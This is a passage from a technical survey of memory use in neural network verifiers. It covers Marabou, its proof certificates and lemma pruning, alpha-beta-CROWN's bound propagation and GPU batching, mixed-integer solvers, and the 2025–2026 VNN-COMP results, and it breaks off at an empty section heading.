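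The instances come from four applications. One set asks whether a robot's navigation network can send it into an endless loop. Another tests a traffic-sign classifier against haze. A third checks whether certain patterns of ReLU phases in ACAS Xu networks always lead to the same advice. The last looks for sets of pixels that are enough by themselves to fix an MNIST classifier's answer, which takes many queries per image. The per-instance results give these approximate ranges of peak memory:

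| Application | Marabou 2.0 | Early version |
|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 6–12 MB | 6–72 MB |
| Traffic signs | 300–570 MB | 600–3,700 MB |
| ACAS Xu phase patterns | 43–64 MB | 270–1,600 MB |
| MNIST explanations | 530–1,100 MB | 500–1,050 MB |

The two medians, 57 MB for version 2.0 and 604 MB for the early version, come from different applications, so the tenfold difference between them doesn't describe any one kind of network. A peak of 57 MB is typical of version 2.0 on ACAS Xu, where the early version usually needed around 1,100 MB, or 19 times as much. The early version's 604 MB matches its lightest traffic-sign runs, for which version 2.0 needed between 300 and 400 MB. Version 2.0 saved no memory on MNIST, where it typically peaked at 528 MB and the early version at 502 MB. Version 2.0's highest peak was 1,101 MB, on an image for which the early version needed 503 MB.

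On the traffic-sign queries, the early version's memory peaks cluster around 604, 782, 943, 1,100, 1,257 and 1,420 MB and continue upwards in steps of roughly 160 MB, as one would expect if each further level of splitting saved another complete state of about that size. Version 2.0 shows at most one comparable step on these queries. On most of the images, it peaked near 400 MB when it finished within about ten seconds and near 560 MB when it took longer. The MNIST figures fit the same explanation if those searches seldom nested their splits, because there would have been few saved states to eliminate. Wu and colleagues credit the change with a drastic cut in memory use but give no separate memory figure for it, so the steps are only circumstantial evidence of how much it saved.

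The results also support the claim that a longer search need not take more memory. On one ACAS Xu query, version 2.0 found a counterexample in 2.3 seconds and peaked at 43 MB. On others it ran for the full hour, about 1,500 times as long, and peaked at about 57 MB, a third more. On MNIST, it peaked at 528 MB on an image that took seven minutes and at 529 MB on one that took 55 minutes.

Lower memory use did not by itself make hard queries solvable. Version 2.0 still timed out on most of the ACAS Xu pattern queries, though it used a small fraction of the early version's memory. The early version was too slow for 26 of the robot-navigation queries, timing out while using 49 to 70 MB, less than 1% of the 8 GB available. Version 2.0 solved all 26 with at most 12 MB, taking between under two seconds and 33 minutes per query.

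### Parallel workers

All of these figures are for a single core. To use more cores, Marabou starts several workers, each a copy of its engine with a preprocessor, a network-level reasoner and a solver. Wu and colleagues don't report memory per worker. If the workers share nothing substantial, the total should be close to the single-core figure times the number of workers. Sixteen workers would then need about 0.9 GB on a typical ACAS Xu query and 8.4 GB on a typical MNIST one, so a query that fits in a laptop's memory with one worker may not fit with sixteen.

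Marabou can use multiple workers in two ways. In split-and-conquer mode, it divides the query into independent parts and hands them to idle workers, dividing a part again where necessary. By default it divides the input region if the network has ten inputs or fewer, as ACAS Xu networks do, and otherwise splits on activation constraints. A worker with a narrower part may settle more ReLUs during preprocessing and store a somewhat smaller problem. In portfolio mode, every worker attempts the whole query with a different random seed, in the hope that one finishes quickly by chance, so the problem is the same size for every worker.

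### Proof production

Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network. An UNSAT answer cannot be checked this way, and a bug or rounding error in the verifier could make it wrong. Marabou therefore has an optional mode that produces a certificate for UNSAT answers, which a separate and much simpler program can check.

The certificate relies on a variant of the Farkas lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. Take one multiplier for each of the m equations in A·V = 0, multiply each equation by its multiplier and add them all up. The result is a single equation,

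c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ = 0.

The equation's left side is largest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. If that largest value is below zero, the equation can't hold, so the constraints have no solution. The lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. The list of m multipliers is called a proof vector.

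The two-ReLU network from earlier shows how this works. Its five equations are

1. p − x₁ − x₂ = 0
2. q + x₁ + x₂ = 0
3. y + a + b = 0
4. a − p − s = 0
5. b − q − t = 0

To prove y > −5, the verifier looks for a counterexample with y ≤ −5. Given the interval bounds a ≤ 4 and b ≤ 4, it splits on the ReLU that computes a.

In the inactive case, a ≤ 0. The left side of equation 3 is then at most −5 + 0 + 4 = −1, so the equation can't hold. The proof vector is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), since equation 3 alone gives the contradiction.

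In the active case, p ≥ 0, and equation 3 gives −5 + 4 + 4 = 3, which is not a contradiction. But adding equations 1 and 2 gives p + q = 0, so q ≤ 0. The other ReLU is therefore inactive, and b ≤ 0. When Marabou derives a bound through an activation function like this, it records the bound as a lemma with its own proof vector. With b ≤ 0, equation 3 gives −5 + 4 + 0 = −1, a contradiction that closes this case too.

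The complete certificate is a proof tree with the same structure as the search. This one has a root, two leaves and one lemma, with three proof vectors of five numbers each. A checker goes through the tree, confirms that the splits cover every case, and repeats the additions.

An ordinary depth-first search can discard a branch once it has closed, but a proof-producing search has to keep it because the closed branches make up the proof. Its memory use therefore grows with the number of cases visited, not only with the depth of the current path.

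Wu and colleagues report that Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. The proof trees had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 13,000 per certified query. Marabou's own checker certified over 99.99% of the leaves, and a trusted logic solver certified the rest. They describe the overhead of generating and checking the proofs as mild.

Memory was a more serious problem. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues ran the proof-producing version of Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with 16 GB of memory and five hours for each. It solved 123 and ran out of memory on the other 57. These networks have only 300 ReLUs. In ordinary mode, Marabou used about 57 MB after an hour on the same kind of network, although the queries were different.

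A rough calculation shows how a small network can fill 16 GB. Isac and colleagues report proof sizes in vectors, not bytes. On the ACAS Xu queries that every tested version solved, the average proof contained 302,021 vectors. Each vector has one entry per equation, so with 605 equations and eight bytes per entry, a vector takes 4.8 kB and the average proof takes about 1.5 GB. At that size, 16 GB would hold about 3.3 million vectors. The true sizes are probably smaller, since preprocessing removes some equations and a compact format can skip zeros.

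### Removing lemmas that the proof doesn't need

Most of those vectors appear to belong to lemmas, since 302,021 vectors per proof is more than 20 times the earlier average of 13,000 leaves. The comparison is inexact because the two experiments certified different sets of queries. Marabou records each lemma as soon as it derives it, whether or not the lemma later helps to close a branch.

In the small network, for example, the verifier could also derive q ≥ 0 in the inactive case, which makes the other ReLU active and forces its gap t to zero. The contradiction in that case comes from y + a + b = 0, which doesn't contain t, so the proof doesn't use the lemma about t, even though the lemma is correct.

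Isac and colleagues use this observation to shrink proofs during the search. Each time a leaf closes, their algorithm finds which variables have nonzero coefficients in the final equation and which lemmas supplied the bounds on them. It then does the same for the proof vectors of those lemmas, going back until it reaches bounds that were in the query or came from a split. Once the search has finished below a node, Marabou can delete any lemmas at that node that no proof vector used.

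A second step removes lemmas that the proof uses but doesn't need. For example, if the left side of the final equation is at most −2, and replacing a lemma's bound with the original one would raise that limit to −1, the contradiction still holds without the lemma. The algorithm tries the lemmas with the smallest effect first, and stops when removing another might raise the limit to zero or above. A variant starts with lemmas that depend on many others, because removing one of those may make a whole chain of lemmas unnecessary.

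Across six benchmarks, the best-performing version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%. It generally added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. On ACAS Xu, the average proof shrank from 302,021 vectors to 53,145 and checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8, while average verification time rose from 266 seconds to 288.

The effect on memory failures was large, though the version with the largest proofs of the three did best:

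| Version, on 180 ACAS Xu queries | Solved | Timed out | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proof production | 123 | 0 | 57 |
| Deleting unused lemmas | 151 | 29 | 0 |
| Also removing lemmas of small effect | 148 | 21 | 11 |
| Also removing lemmas with many dependencies | 140 | 20 | 20 |

Deleting unused lemmas eliminated every memory failure. Of the 57 queries that had run out of memory, about half finished and the rest ran out of time. The two more thorough versions produced slightly smaller proofs but ran out of memory more often. Isac and colleagues don't explain why. The extra records the algorithms need may be part of the reason, because adding those records without deleting anything raised the number of memory failures from 57 to 59.

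Network size alone doesn't determine whether proof production runs out of memory. One benchmark used an MNIST classifier with 1,750 ReLUs, almost six times as many as ACAS Xu. With the same limits, the original version timed out on 81 of 189 queries and never ran out of memory. Its proofs contained only 49,202 vectors on average. Each vector is longer on a larger network, but the solver takes longer on each step, so it produces fewer vectors in five hours.

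A language benchmark whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs was at the other extreme. With 2 GB and two and a half hours per query, the original version ran out of memory on 272 of 1,080 queries and timed out on 13. The most effective version here still ran out of memory on 208. On a small wine classifier with several kinds of activation function, minimization increased the number of memory failures from one to between three and five.

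In 2024, Wu and colleagues listed parallel mode among the Marabou features that did not yet support proof production, so a single run could not need memory for both proofs and multiple workers. Isac and colleagues leave to future work proofs for bounds from abstract interpretation, the family of methods that the network-level reasoner uses. Without these bounds, a search may need more splits, which would make its proof longer.

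### Learned conflicts

Marabou can also keep information about closed branches for its own use. When it finds that a combination of phases is impossible, it can record the combination as a conflict, for example "ReLU 3 active, ReLU 8 inactive and ReLU 20 active cannot occur together". If the search later fixes two of these phases, Marabou can infer that the third ReLU must be in its other phase.

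Elsaleh and colleagues store such conflicts in a pool and reuse them across related queries on the same network. A conflict remains valid if the new query allows only inputs and outputs that the old one allowed, because a combination that is impossible in a region is impossible in any part of it. In a search for the largest radius at which a classifier is robust, for example, a query can reuse conflicts from larger radii but not from smaller ones. At the start of each query, Marabou loads the applicable conflicts into a SAT solver, a program that reasons about true-or-false variables. The implementation also keeps the encoded network between queries, so Marabou can change the constraints on inputs and outputs without rebuilding everything.

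On an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons, this reduced the average time to find the robustness radius from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. The number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. On queries about a spacecraft docking controller, where Marabou repeatedly halved the input region, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. In searches for small sets of pixels that determine a traffic-sign classifier's answer, the sets shrank faster but ended at nearly the same size, 844 pixels instead of 849.

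Elsaleh and colleagues report no memory measurements, but Marabou probably needed little memory to store the conflicts. In their experiments, it recorded an average of 107 conflicts per image for MNIST, 92 per image for the traffic signs and 8 per task for the spacecraft. A conflict lists each ReLU at most once, so on the MNIST network it has at most 512 entries. At four bytes per entry, 107 conflicts take no more than 220 kB, plus the SAT solver's own bookkeeping.

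The pool could grow much larger in a long search. Marabou adds a conflict for every branch that the bounds close, unless the pool already contains a more general one, and it doesn't shorten conflicts before storing them. Even unshortened, a conflict is far smaller than a proof. One with 50 phases takes about 200 bytes, compared with up to 4.8 kB for a single ACAS Xu proof vector, and it needs no supporting lemmas. A million such conflicts would take about 200 MB.

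## Memory in GPU bound propagation and mixed-integer solvers

In ordinary mode, each Marabou worker handles one subproblem at a time, so its memory use depends mainly on the size of the problem and the depth of the current path. alpha-beta-CROWN bounds thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU and needs working space for all of them in the GPU's own memory, which was 48 or 80 GB in the experiments below. Mixed-integer solvers such as Gurobi run on CPUs, but they can build up a long list of unresolved subproblems.

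### Two lines around each ReLU

alpha-beta-CROWN gets its bounds from CROWN, a kind of bound propagation that carries linear functions through the network instead of intervals. CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

- max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
- max(0, z) ≥ αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1.

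The upper line is the one Planet used, and l and u determine it completely. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound.

CROWN then works backwards from the output (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). It writes the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer, replaces each ReLU with one of its two lines, substitutes the weighted sums that feed those ReLUs, and repeats until only the network's inputs remain. For a lower bound on the output, it uses the lower line for ReLUs with positive coefficients and the upper line for those with negative coefficients.

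In the two-ReLU network from earlier, p and q both lie between −4 and 4, and the pass takes three steps:

1. The output is y = −a − b.
2. Both coefficients are negative, so both ReLUs take their upper lines, a ≤ (p + 4)/2 and b ≤ (q + 4)/2. This gives y ≥ −p/2 − q/2 − 4.
3. Substituting p = x₁ + x₂ and q = −x₁ − x₂ cancels both inputs and leaves y ≥ −4.

This general procedure gives the same bound as the same two lines did earlier. In a larger network, some inputs usually remain after the last step. The minimum over a box is still easy to find, because we can set each input to whichever end of its range makes the result smaller.

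The pass carries a list of coefficients, here (−1, −1) for a and b. For one property, the list has one entry per neuron in the current layer, which takes little memory. But step 2 also needs l and u for every ReLU, and the simple way to get tight values is to run the same backward pass from each hidden neuron. CROWN does this for a whole layer at once, with one row of coefficients per neuron. If that layer and the previous one each have h neurons, the coefficients form an h × h matrix, as large as the weight matrix between the two layers.

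### Adjustable slopes

The choice of slope matters for the upper bound on y. The coefficients of a and b are again negative, so an upper bound uses the lower lines, a ≥ α₁p and b ≥ α₂q. The result is

y ≤ −α₁p − α₂q = (α₂ − α₁)(x₁ + x₂).

Equal slopes give y ≤ 0, which is exact. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the looser bound y ≤ 4. Plain CROWN picks each slope by a fixed rule, typically 1 if u ≥ −l and 0 otherwise.

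*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) made the slopes adjustable and tuned them by gradient steps, a method now known as alpha-CROWN. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop tuning at any point and remain sound. It can also tune the slopes used to compute the hidden-layer bounds, which brings the two lines around each ReLU closer together. A linear program keeps the hidden-layer bounds fixed, so alpha-CROWN can give a tighter bound.

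This freedom uses more memory, because each backward pass can have its own slopes. A ReLU in the first layer may need one slope for the final property and others for the bounds on the second, third and fourth layers. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) estimated that a network with L layers of d neurons would need on the order of L²d² slopes if each hidden neuron had its own set, which they considered too many to optimize efficiently. Their method lets all neurons in a layer share a set, which reduces the number to the order of L²d.

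### How splits enter the bounds

When the search fixes a ReLU's phase, CROWN can replace that ReLU with an exact linear function, but it cannot use the accompanying inequality on the ReLU's input. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that a simple split may therefore fail to tighten the bounds.

Suppose the search in the small network has fixed p ≥ 0. Then b can be at most zero, because q = −p. CROWN's upper line gives b ≤ (q + 4)/2 = 2 − p/2, but CROWN maximizes this bound over the whole box, including inputs for which p = −4, and gets b ≤ 4.

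beta-CROWN adds a multiple of the inequality to the bound. Since p ≥ 0, the bound

b ≤ 2 − p/2 + βp

holds for any β ≥ 0 in this branch. With β = ½ the terms in p cancel, and b ≤ 2. A linear program with the same upper line would give 2 as well. Wang and colleagues proved that, with the best slopes and multipliers, beta-CROWN always matches the linear program if the hidden-layer bounds stay fixed. A second split closes the remaining gap. If b's own ReLU is active, then b = q = −p, so b ≤ −p + βp, and β = 1 gives the exact answer, b ≤ 0.

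The multipliers also make the search complete. Some combinations of phases contradict each other, and plain CROWN can't always detect this, so Xu and colleagues sometimes had to call a linear-programming solver. In beta-CROWN, when phases contradict each other, optimizing the multipliers can raise the lower bound without limit, so the verifier can discard the subproblem. The extra memory is small, since a subproblem reached after 20 splits has only 20 active multipliers in each backward pass.

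Without linear programs, almost all of the work is matrix multiplication, which a GPU can do for many subproblems at once. Wang and colleagues compared beta-CROWN with an earlier verifier that used the same rule for choosing splits but solved a linear program for each subproblem. On 100 properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit on each, the earlier verifier averaged 1,021 subproblems in 2,368 seconds, and beta-CROWN averaged 509,609 in 226 seconds. That is roughly 5,000 times as many subproblems per second, though the earlier figures came from a different publication and presumably different hardware. The share of properties that timed out fell from 36% to 6%.

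### Which arrays grow, and how fast

The table gives estimated sizes of the main arrays for the image classifier with four layers of 1,024 ReLUs. The estimates are for the case where every ReLU is unstable and each number takes four bytes, the usual size on GPUs.

| Array | One subproblem | 4,096 subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15.8 MB | 15.8 MB |
| Lower and upper bounds of every ReLU | 33 kB | 134 MB |
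| Coefficients for one property, at one layer | 4 kB | 17 MB |
| Coefficient matrix for bounding a hidden layer | 4.2 MB | 17 GB |
| Slopes for one property | 16 kB | 67 MB |
| Slopes for hidden-layer bounds, shared within each layer | 49 kB | 201 MB |
| Slopes for hidden-layer bounds, one set per neuron | 50 MB | 206 GB |

The weights and the coefficient matrices for hidden layers grow with the square of the width. All subproblems share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own coefficients because these depend on its splits and slopes. The verifier needs the 17 GB only if it recomputes hidden-layer bounds for the whole batch at once. It can instead reuse the bounds from the subproblem it split, which remain valid but may be looser than recomputed ones.

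The slopes form a tensor, an array with more than two dimensions. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives its size as layers × properties × batch size × neurons, so doubling any one of these doubles the memory the slopes need. Tuning also requires storing a gradient for each slope and intermediate results from the backward pass, which the table leaves out.

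### A formula for peak memory, and how well it fits

Vorobyov and Ilyushin studied whether several GPUs could share the memory load of auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for alpha-beta-CROWN. They start from a simple estimate for CROWN without branching. A network with d layers of width h needs a peak of about

(d + C)h²

numbers, where C is how many coefficient matrices the GPU holds at one time. The term dh² stands for the weights.

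They then measured fully connected networks with 784 inputs on GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. The values in the second column below come from their formula with C = 4, the largest value they considered, and four bytes per number.

| Network | Formula, C = 4 | One GPU, measured | Two GPUs with divided weights, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 4,096 | 537 MB | 3,800 MB | 2,527 MB |
| 4 layers of 8,192 | 2,147 MB | 14,759 MB | 9,782 MB |
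| 8 layers of 4,096 | 805 MB | 16,726 MB | 10,232 MB |

The measurements support the formula's term for width. Doubling the width at four layers raised peak memory 3.9 times, close to the predicted factor of four. But doubling the number of layers raised the peak 4.4 times, while the formula predicts 1.5. The formula also underestimates the peak itself, by a factor of about seven for the four-layer networks and 21 for the eight-layer one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin offer it only as a first-order explanation, and attribute part of the excess to buffers that auto_LiRPA allocates while it builds its internal model of the network. Measuring the peak on the actual network is therefore a more reliable way to plan a run than using the formula.

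### Dividing the network between GPUs

The last column of the table comes from fully sharded data parallelism, a technique from the training of large models. Each of P GPUs permanently stores 1/P of every weight matrix. Just before a layer's computation, the GPUs assemble the full matrix from their parts, and they free it again straight afterwards. The formula becomes

(d/P + 1 + C)h²,

where the 1 stands for the one matrix that is complete at any moment.

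With two GPUs, this cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on the three wide networks. The bounds were bit-for-bit identical because every GPU performs the same arithmetic as before. On networks with layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer, the saving was negligible.

The formula predicts a saving of at most about a fifth for the four-layer networks. Part of the difference probably comes from the buffers, because memory use on the three wide networks had fallen by 82% to 90% before any bound computation began, and halving the weights can save at most half of the space they take up. Dividing the weights also has limited benefit because each GPU still holds complete coefficient matrices. With d = 4 and C = 4, the formula gives a maximum saving of 37.5% even with an unlimited number of GPUs, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested only two.

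Tensor parallelism divides the computation as well as the weights. With two GPUs, each handles half of the neurons in a layer, including their coefficients, and the GPUs add their partial results. For a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs, peak memory fell from 26,826 MB on one GPU to 13,513 MB on each of two. The weights take about 4 GB, so most of the original peak came from other arrays. The run bounded 2,048 input regions at once, and storing just one coefficient per hidden neuron per region takes another 2.1 GB.

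The bounds can be looser in deeper networks. When a ReLU lies between two divided layers, computing exact CROWN bounds on its input would require extra communication between the GPUs, so the implementation uses interval arithmetic there instead. On MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, the output bounds matched the single-GPU bounds for two layers, but differed by up to 5.6 for four layers and up to 792 for six. They were still sound, but a bound that loose is unlikely to prove anything. The near-perfect halving of memory was obtained on a network with one hidden layer, where this problem does not arise.

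### Memory during branch and bound

Dividing the weights stopped helping once the verifier began to branch. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran exactly ten rounds of branch and bound on the six-layer MNIST network, whose weights take about 1.5 MB:

| Batch size | Subproblems in ten rounds | Peak, one GPU | Peak, weights divided between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6,236 | 211.7 MB | 215.7 MB each |
| 4,096 | 49,888 | 1,537.3 MB | 1,541.4 MB each |

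Making the batch eight times as large raised peak memory by a factor of 7.3. If memory grows linearly with batch size, the run needs about 22 MB plus 0.37 MB for each subproblem in the batch. At that rate, a 48 GB card could process about 130,000 subproblems at once. Dividing the weights added 4 MB of overhead, and storing them in 8 bits instead of 32 would save only about 1 MB.

From these runs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that slopes, not weights, take up most of the memory during branch and bound. Weights are clearly a small part, at about 0.1% of the larger peak, but the evidence about slopes is less direct. They estimate that slopes take about 1.5 GB, which is practically the whole peak and leaves almost no room for coefficients and bounds, which also grow with the batch. The 0.37 MB per subproblem is about 92,000 numbers, or 60 for each of the network's 1,536 ReLUs. Multiple sets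 of slopes and their gradients could explain much of that, but the measurements do not separate them from the other arrays.

Other architectures show the same imbalance. A small vision transformer, which applies the type of network used in language models to images, has about 75,000 parameters and 0.3 MB of weights but peaked at 1,020 MB on a run with only 78 subproblems. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate that a large CIFAR-100 network with about 95 MB of weights needed more than 4 GB for slopes, and its run peaked at 4,611 MB. Alpha-CROWN proved the property on that run before any branching, so slopes can take up most of the memory even when there is only one region to bound.

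An early version of these experiments seemed to show a 27-fold advantage for divided weights because a setting let the single-GPU version enlarge its batches automatically, so the two versions processed different workloads. The final comparison fixes the batch size for both. Memory figures for alpha-beta-CROWN mean little without the batch size, because the tool may enlarge its batches to fill the GPU's available memory.

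Published measurements of memory use are still rare. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) compares Luna, a new C++ implementation of alpha-CROWN, with auto_LiRPA. It reports bound widths, running times and the number of instances finished, but not memory use. CPU jobs were limited to 192 GB of memory, and GPU jobs to 80 GB of GPU memory plus 64 GB of main memory. Both tools finished every GPU run, including those on networks with up to 67 million parameters, so their peak memory use stayed within those limits. All the CPU runs that failed ran out of time. None of the runs involved branching.

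Luna saves some memory by creating slopes only for unstable ReLUs, so if a tenth of a network's ReLUs are unstable, it needs a tenth as many slopes. But it keeps separate slopes for lower and upper bounds, and for each layer from which a backward pass starts, because sharing them often gives looser bounds. LeCates and Wu are working on integrating Luna into Marabou, which would add these slope arrays to Marabou's own memory use.

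### Batch size and open subproblems

Large batches make use of a GPU's parallel hardware, which would sit partly idle if it received one subproblem at a time. Memory limits the batch size. In the MNIST runs, 7.3 times the memory allowed the verifier to examine eight times as many subproblems in the same number of rounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give no running times for those rounds, so the speedup is unknown. Once the GPU is fully busy, a larger batch makes each round longer and brings little further gain in speed.

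Batching also lengthens the list of pending subproblems. Li and colleagues describe a version of alpha-beta-CROWN's search that splits the input region and keeps unsettled subproblems on a stack. In each round, the verifier takes up to B subproblems from the top, bounds them together, splits those it can't prove and puts the halves back. With B = 1, this is depth-first search.

In the earlier example, where every branch closes after 20 splits, a depth-first search held at most 21 subproblems and a level-by-level search held about a million. With batches of 4,096, the stack grows to 4,096 entries after 12 levels of splitting, then gains another 4,096 with each further level, to a maximum of 36,864. Batching therefore needs far more storage than depth-first search but far less than level-by-level search, because the stack gains at most one batch per level.

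How much memory each waiting subproblem takes depends on what the verifier saves with it. A box in five input dimensions takes only ten numbers. If the verifier saved the bounds of all 4,096 ReLUs in the image classifier, each entry would take 33 kB and the full stack 1.2 GB. The verifier can keep waiting entries in main memory and copy only the current batch to the GPU.

### Open nodes in a mixed-integer solver

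Mixed-integer solvers also use branch and bound. At each subproblem, or node, they solve a linear program with some of the phase variables δ fixed and the others relaxed.

The manual for an older version of the solver CPLEX, then sold by ILOG, describes running out of memory as a very common difficulty. CPLEX saved a basis for every unexplored node, recording which variables were basic and which bound each of the others was at. This let it resume the simplex method from a nearby solution instead of starting over.

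With every ReLU unstable, the mixed-integer encoding given earlier has 910 variables and 1,205 constraints for an ACAS Xu network, and 13,082 variables and 16,394 constraints for the image classifier. If the solver stores a basis with each open node, using one byte for each variable and constraint, a node takes about 2 kB for ACAS Xu and 29 kB for the classifier. A million open nodes would then take roughly 2.1 GB for ACAS Xu and 29 GB for the classifier. Real solvers may pack a basis more tightly, but they also save other data with each node.

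The number of open nodes depends on the order of the search. Many solvers explore the node with the best bound first, which can leave a very long list of open nodes. Gurobi advises users that memory use usually grows steadily as the tree expands. Memory use also commonly peaks at the start, when the solver runs several algorithms in parallel on the first linear program. ILOG warned that when a run fails, it is difficult to tell how much more memory it would have needed.

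### The usual remedies

The standard first step is to move nodes to disk. Gurobi's *MIP Models* recommends doing this once the stored nodes exceed 0.5 GB. CPLEX could compress nodes in memory, write them to disk, or both. FICO's *TREEMEMORYLIMIT* documents a setting that makes the Xpress solver write the less promising parts of the tree to a file. Disk access is slower than memory access, and none of these methods helps if the solver runs out of memory on the first linear program.

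Using fewer threads also saves memory, because Gurobi gives each thread its own copy of the model, along with several other large data structures. By default it uses up to 32 threads. Storing 32 sparse copies of the constraint matrix takes about 5 MB for ACAS Xu and at least 1.5 GB for the image classifier, not counting the other structures. Fewer threads can even be faster, because threads spend time coordinating. Gurobi can also stop cleanly at a user-set memory limit, keep its results so far, and resume with fewer threads.

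Depth-first search saves memory by keeping the list of open nodes short. On IBM's user forum, SystemAdmin (2012, *Error*) recommended it to a CPLEX user as very memory-friendly but warned that it may degrade performance. In ordinary optimization, depth-first search can spend a long time on nodes that the solver would have discarded if it had first found a better solution elsewhere.

That drawback matters less in verification, where the solver can discard a node as soon as the node's bound is above zero, whatever it has found elsewhere. If the property holds, the solver has to close every branch, so the order makes little difference as long as it chooses the same splits. The order matters when a counterexample exists, because the search can stop on reaching it. Oliva, the tool presented in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang,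 Bandara and colleagues, 2025), starts with the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. It ran up to 80 times faster than existing tools on CIFAR-10 and was particularly effective on properties that turned out to be false. Depth-first search therefore saves memory with little extra work when a property is probably true, but when the property is false, it may take longer to find a counterexample that the solver could have reached early by keeping a longer list of open nodes.

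## Whether time or memory runs out first

Marabou often ran out of memory on the small ACAS Xu networks when it had to produce proofs, but needed very little memory in ordinary mode. The annual competition is a broader test because it runs many tools on the same queries, with fixed machines and time limits.

### The 2026 competition

Each team picks one of three rented cloud machines of equal cost. The choices were the same in 2025 and 2026:

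| Virtual cores | Main memory | GPU memory | Tools in 2025 | Tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61 GB | 16 GB | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 256 GB | no GPU | 3 | 3 |
| 32 | 128 GB | 24 GB | 4 | 10 |

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists alpha-beta-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. PyRAT ran that year on a machine with 256 GB of main memory and no GPU. In 2026 its team switched to the GPU machine, which had half as much main memory, and PyRAT came third again. Most teams also chose the GPU machine, which suggests that they needed speed more than main memory.

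The 2026 queries had an average time limit of 141 seconds. alpha-beta-CROWN won again, on the machine with a 24 GB GPU, and left 209 of the 3,373 main-track queries unsolved. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 265 unsolved. The results that Ladner and colleagues give for each benchmark show which networks defeated the winner:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
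|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 of 194 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
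| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

Network size does not appear to be the main obstacle. The verifier solved 264 of 265 queries on the first four benchmarks in the table, which contain the largest networks. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet they account for 77 of the verifier's 209 failures, more than any other benchmark.

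Part of this pattern comes from how the benchmarks were made. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision-transformer benchmarks exclude images that a simple bounding pass could already verify. The VGG16 queries range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The tool ACT reported all 200 vision-transformer properties as proved, 77 more than the winner. The vision-transformer benchmark also excludes most images with known counterexamples, so it would probably not expose a tool that wrongly reports a property as proved. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

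### The largest network verified

VGG16 is the largest network in either year's competition. Three other tools also proved most of its properties in 2026. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The time limit averaged 20 minutes per query.

The standard VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs. A dense constraint matrix for H = 13.6 million would take nearly 9 million gigabytes, by the earlier estimate of 48H² bytes. The weights take about 550 MB at four bytes each, which fits easily on a 24 GB GPU. A verifier can therefore handle this network only if it avoids building the dense matrix, as bound propagation does.

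The size of the problem also depends on the input region. The first layer has 3.2 million neurons, each computed from a 3 × 3 patch of the image. A single pixel falls in at most nine patches, so changing it affects at most nine neurons in each of the layer's 64 filters, or 576 in total. The other neurons in that layer stay constant. The effect spreads in later layers, but the verifier starts with a far smaller problem than the parameter count suggests.

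These proofs cover 18 chosen regions, so they don't show that VGG16 is robust in general. A proof about changes to a few pixels doesn't apply to an image in which every pixel changes.

### How the competition records failures

In both years, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150. A timeout, a crash and an answer of "unknown" all earned zero, so the rankings can't show how often tools failed because they ran out of memory. The 2026 tables count proofs, counterexamples and wrong answers. In the list of individual runs, a dash marks a query without a result, whether the tool ran for the full time or crashed after a second.

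A shortage of memory may cause a timeout instead of a crash, because handling fewer subproblems at once to save memory can slow a search down. The developer of Agate, another 2026 entrant, reduced the number it handled at once on benchmarks with large models, presumably to fit them into GPU memory. The nnenum team changed how its tool handles convolutions in 2026 to reduce their memory use. The team listed VGG16 among its benchmarks, but nnenum does not appear in the VGG16 results even though it ran on the machine with 256 GB. A lack of either time or memory could have stopped it.

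### Working out the cause from running times

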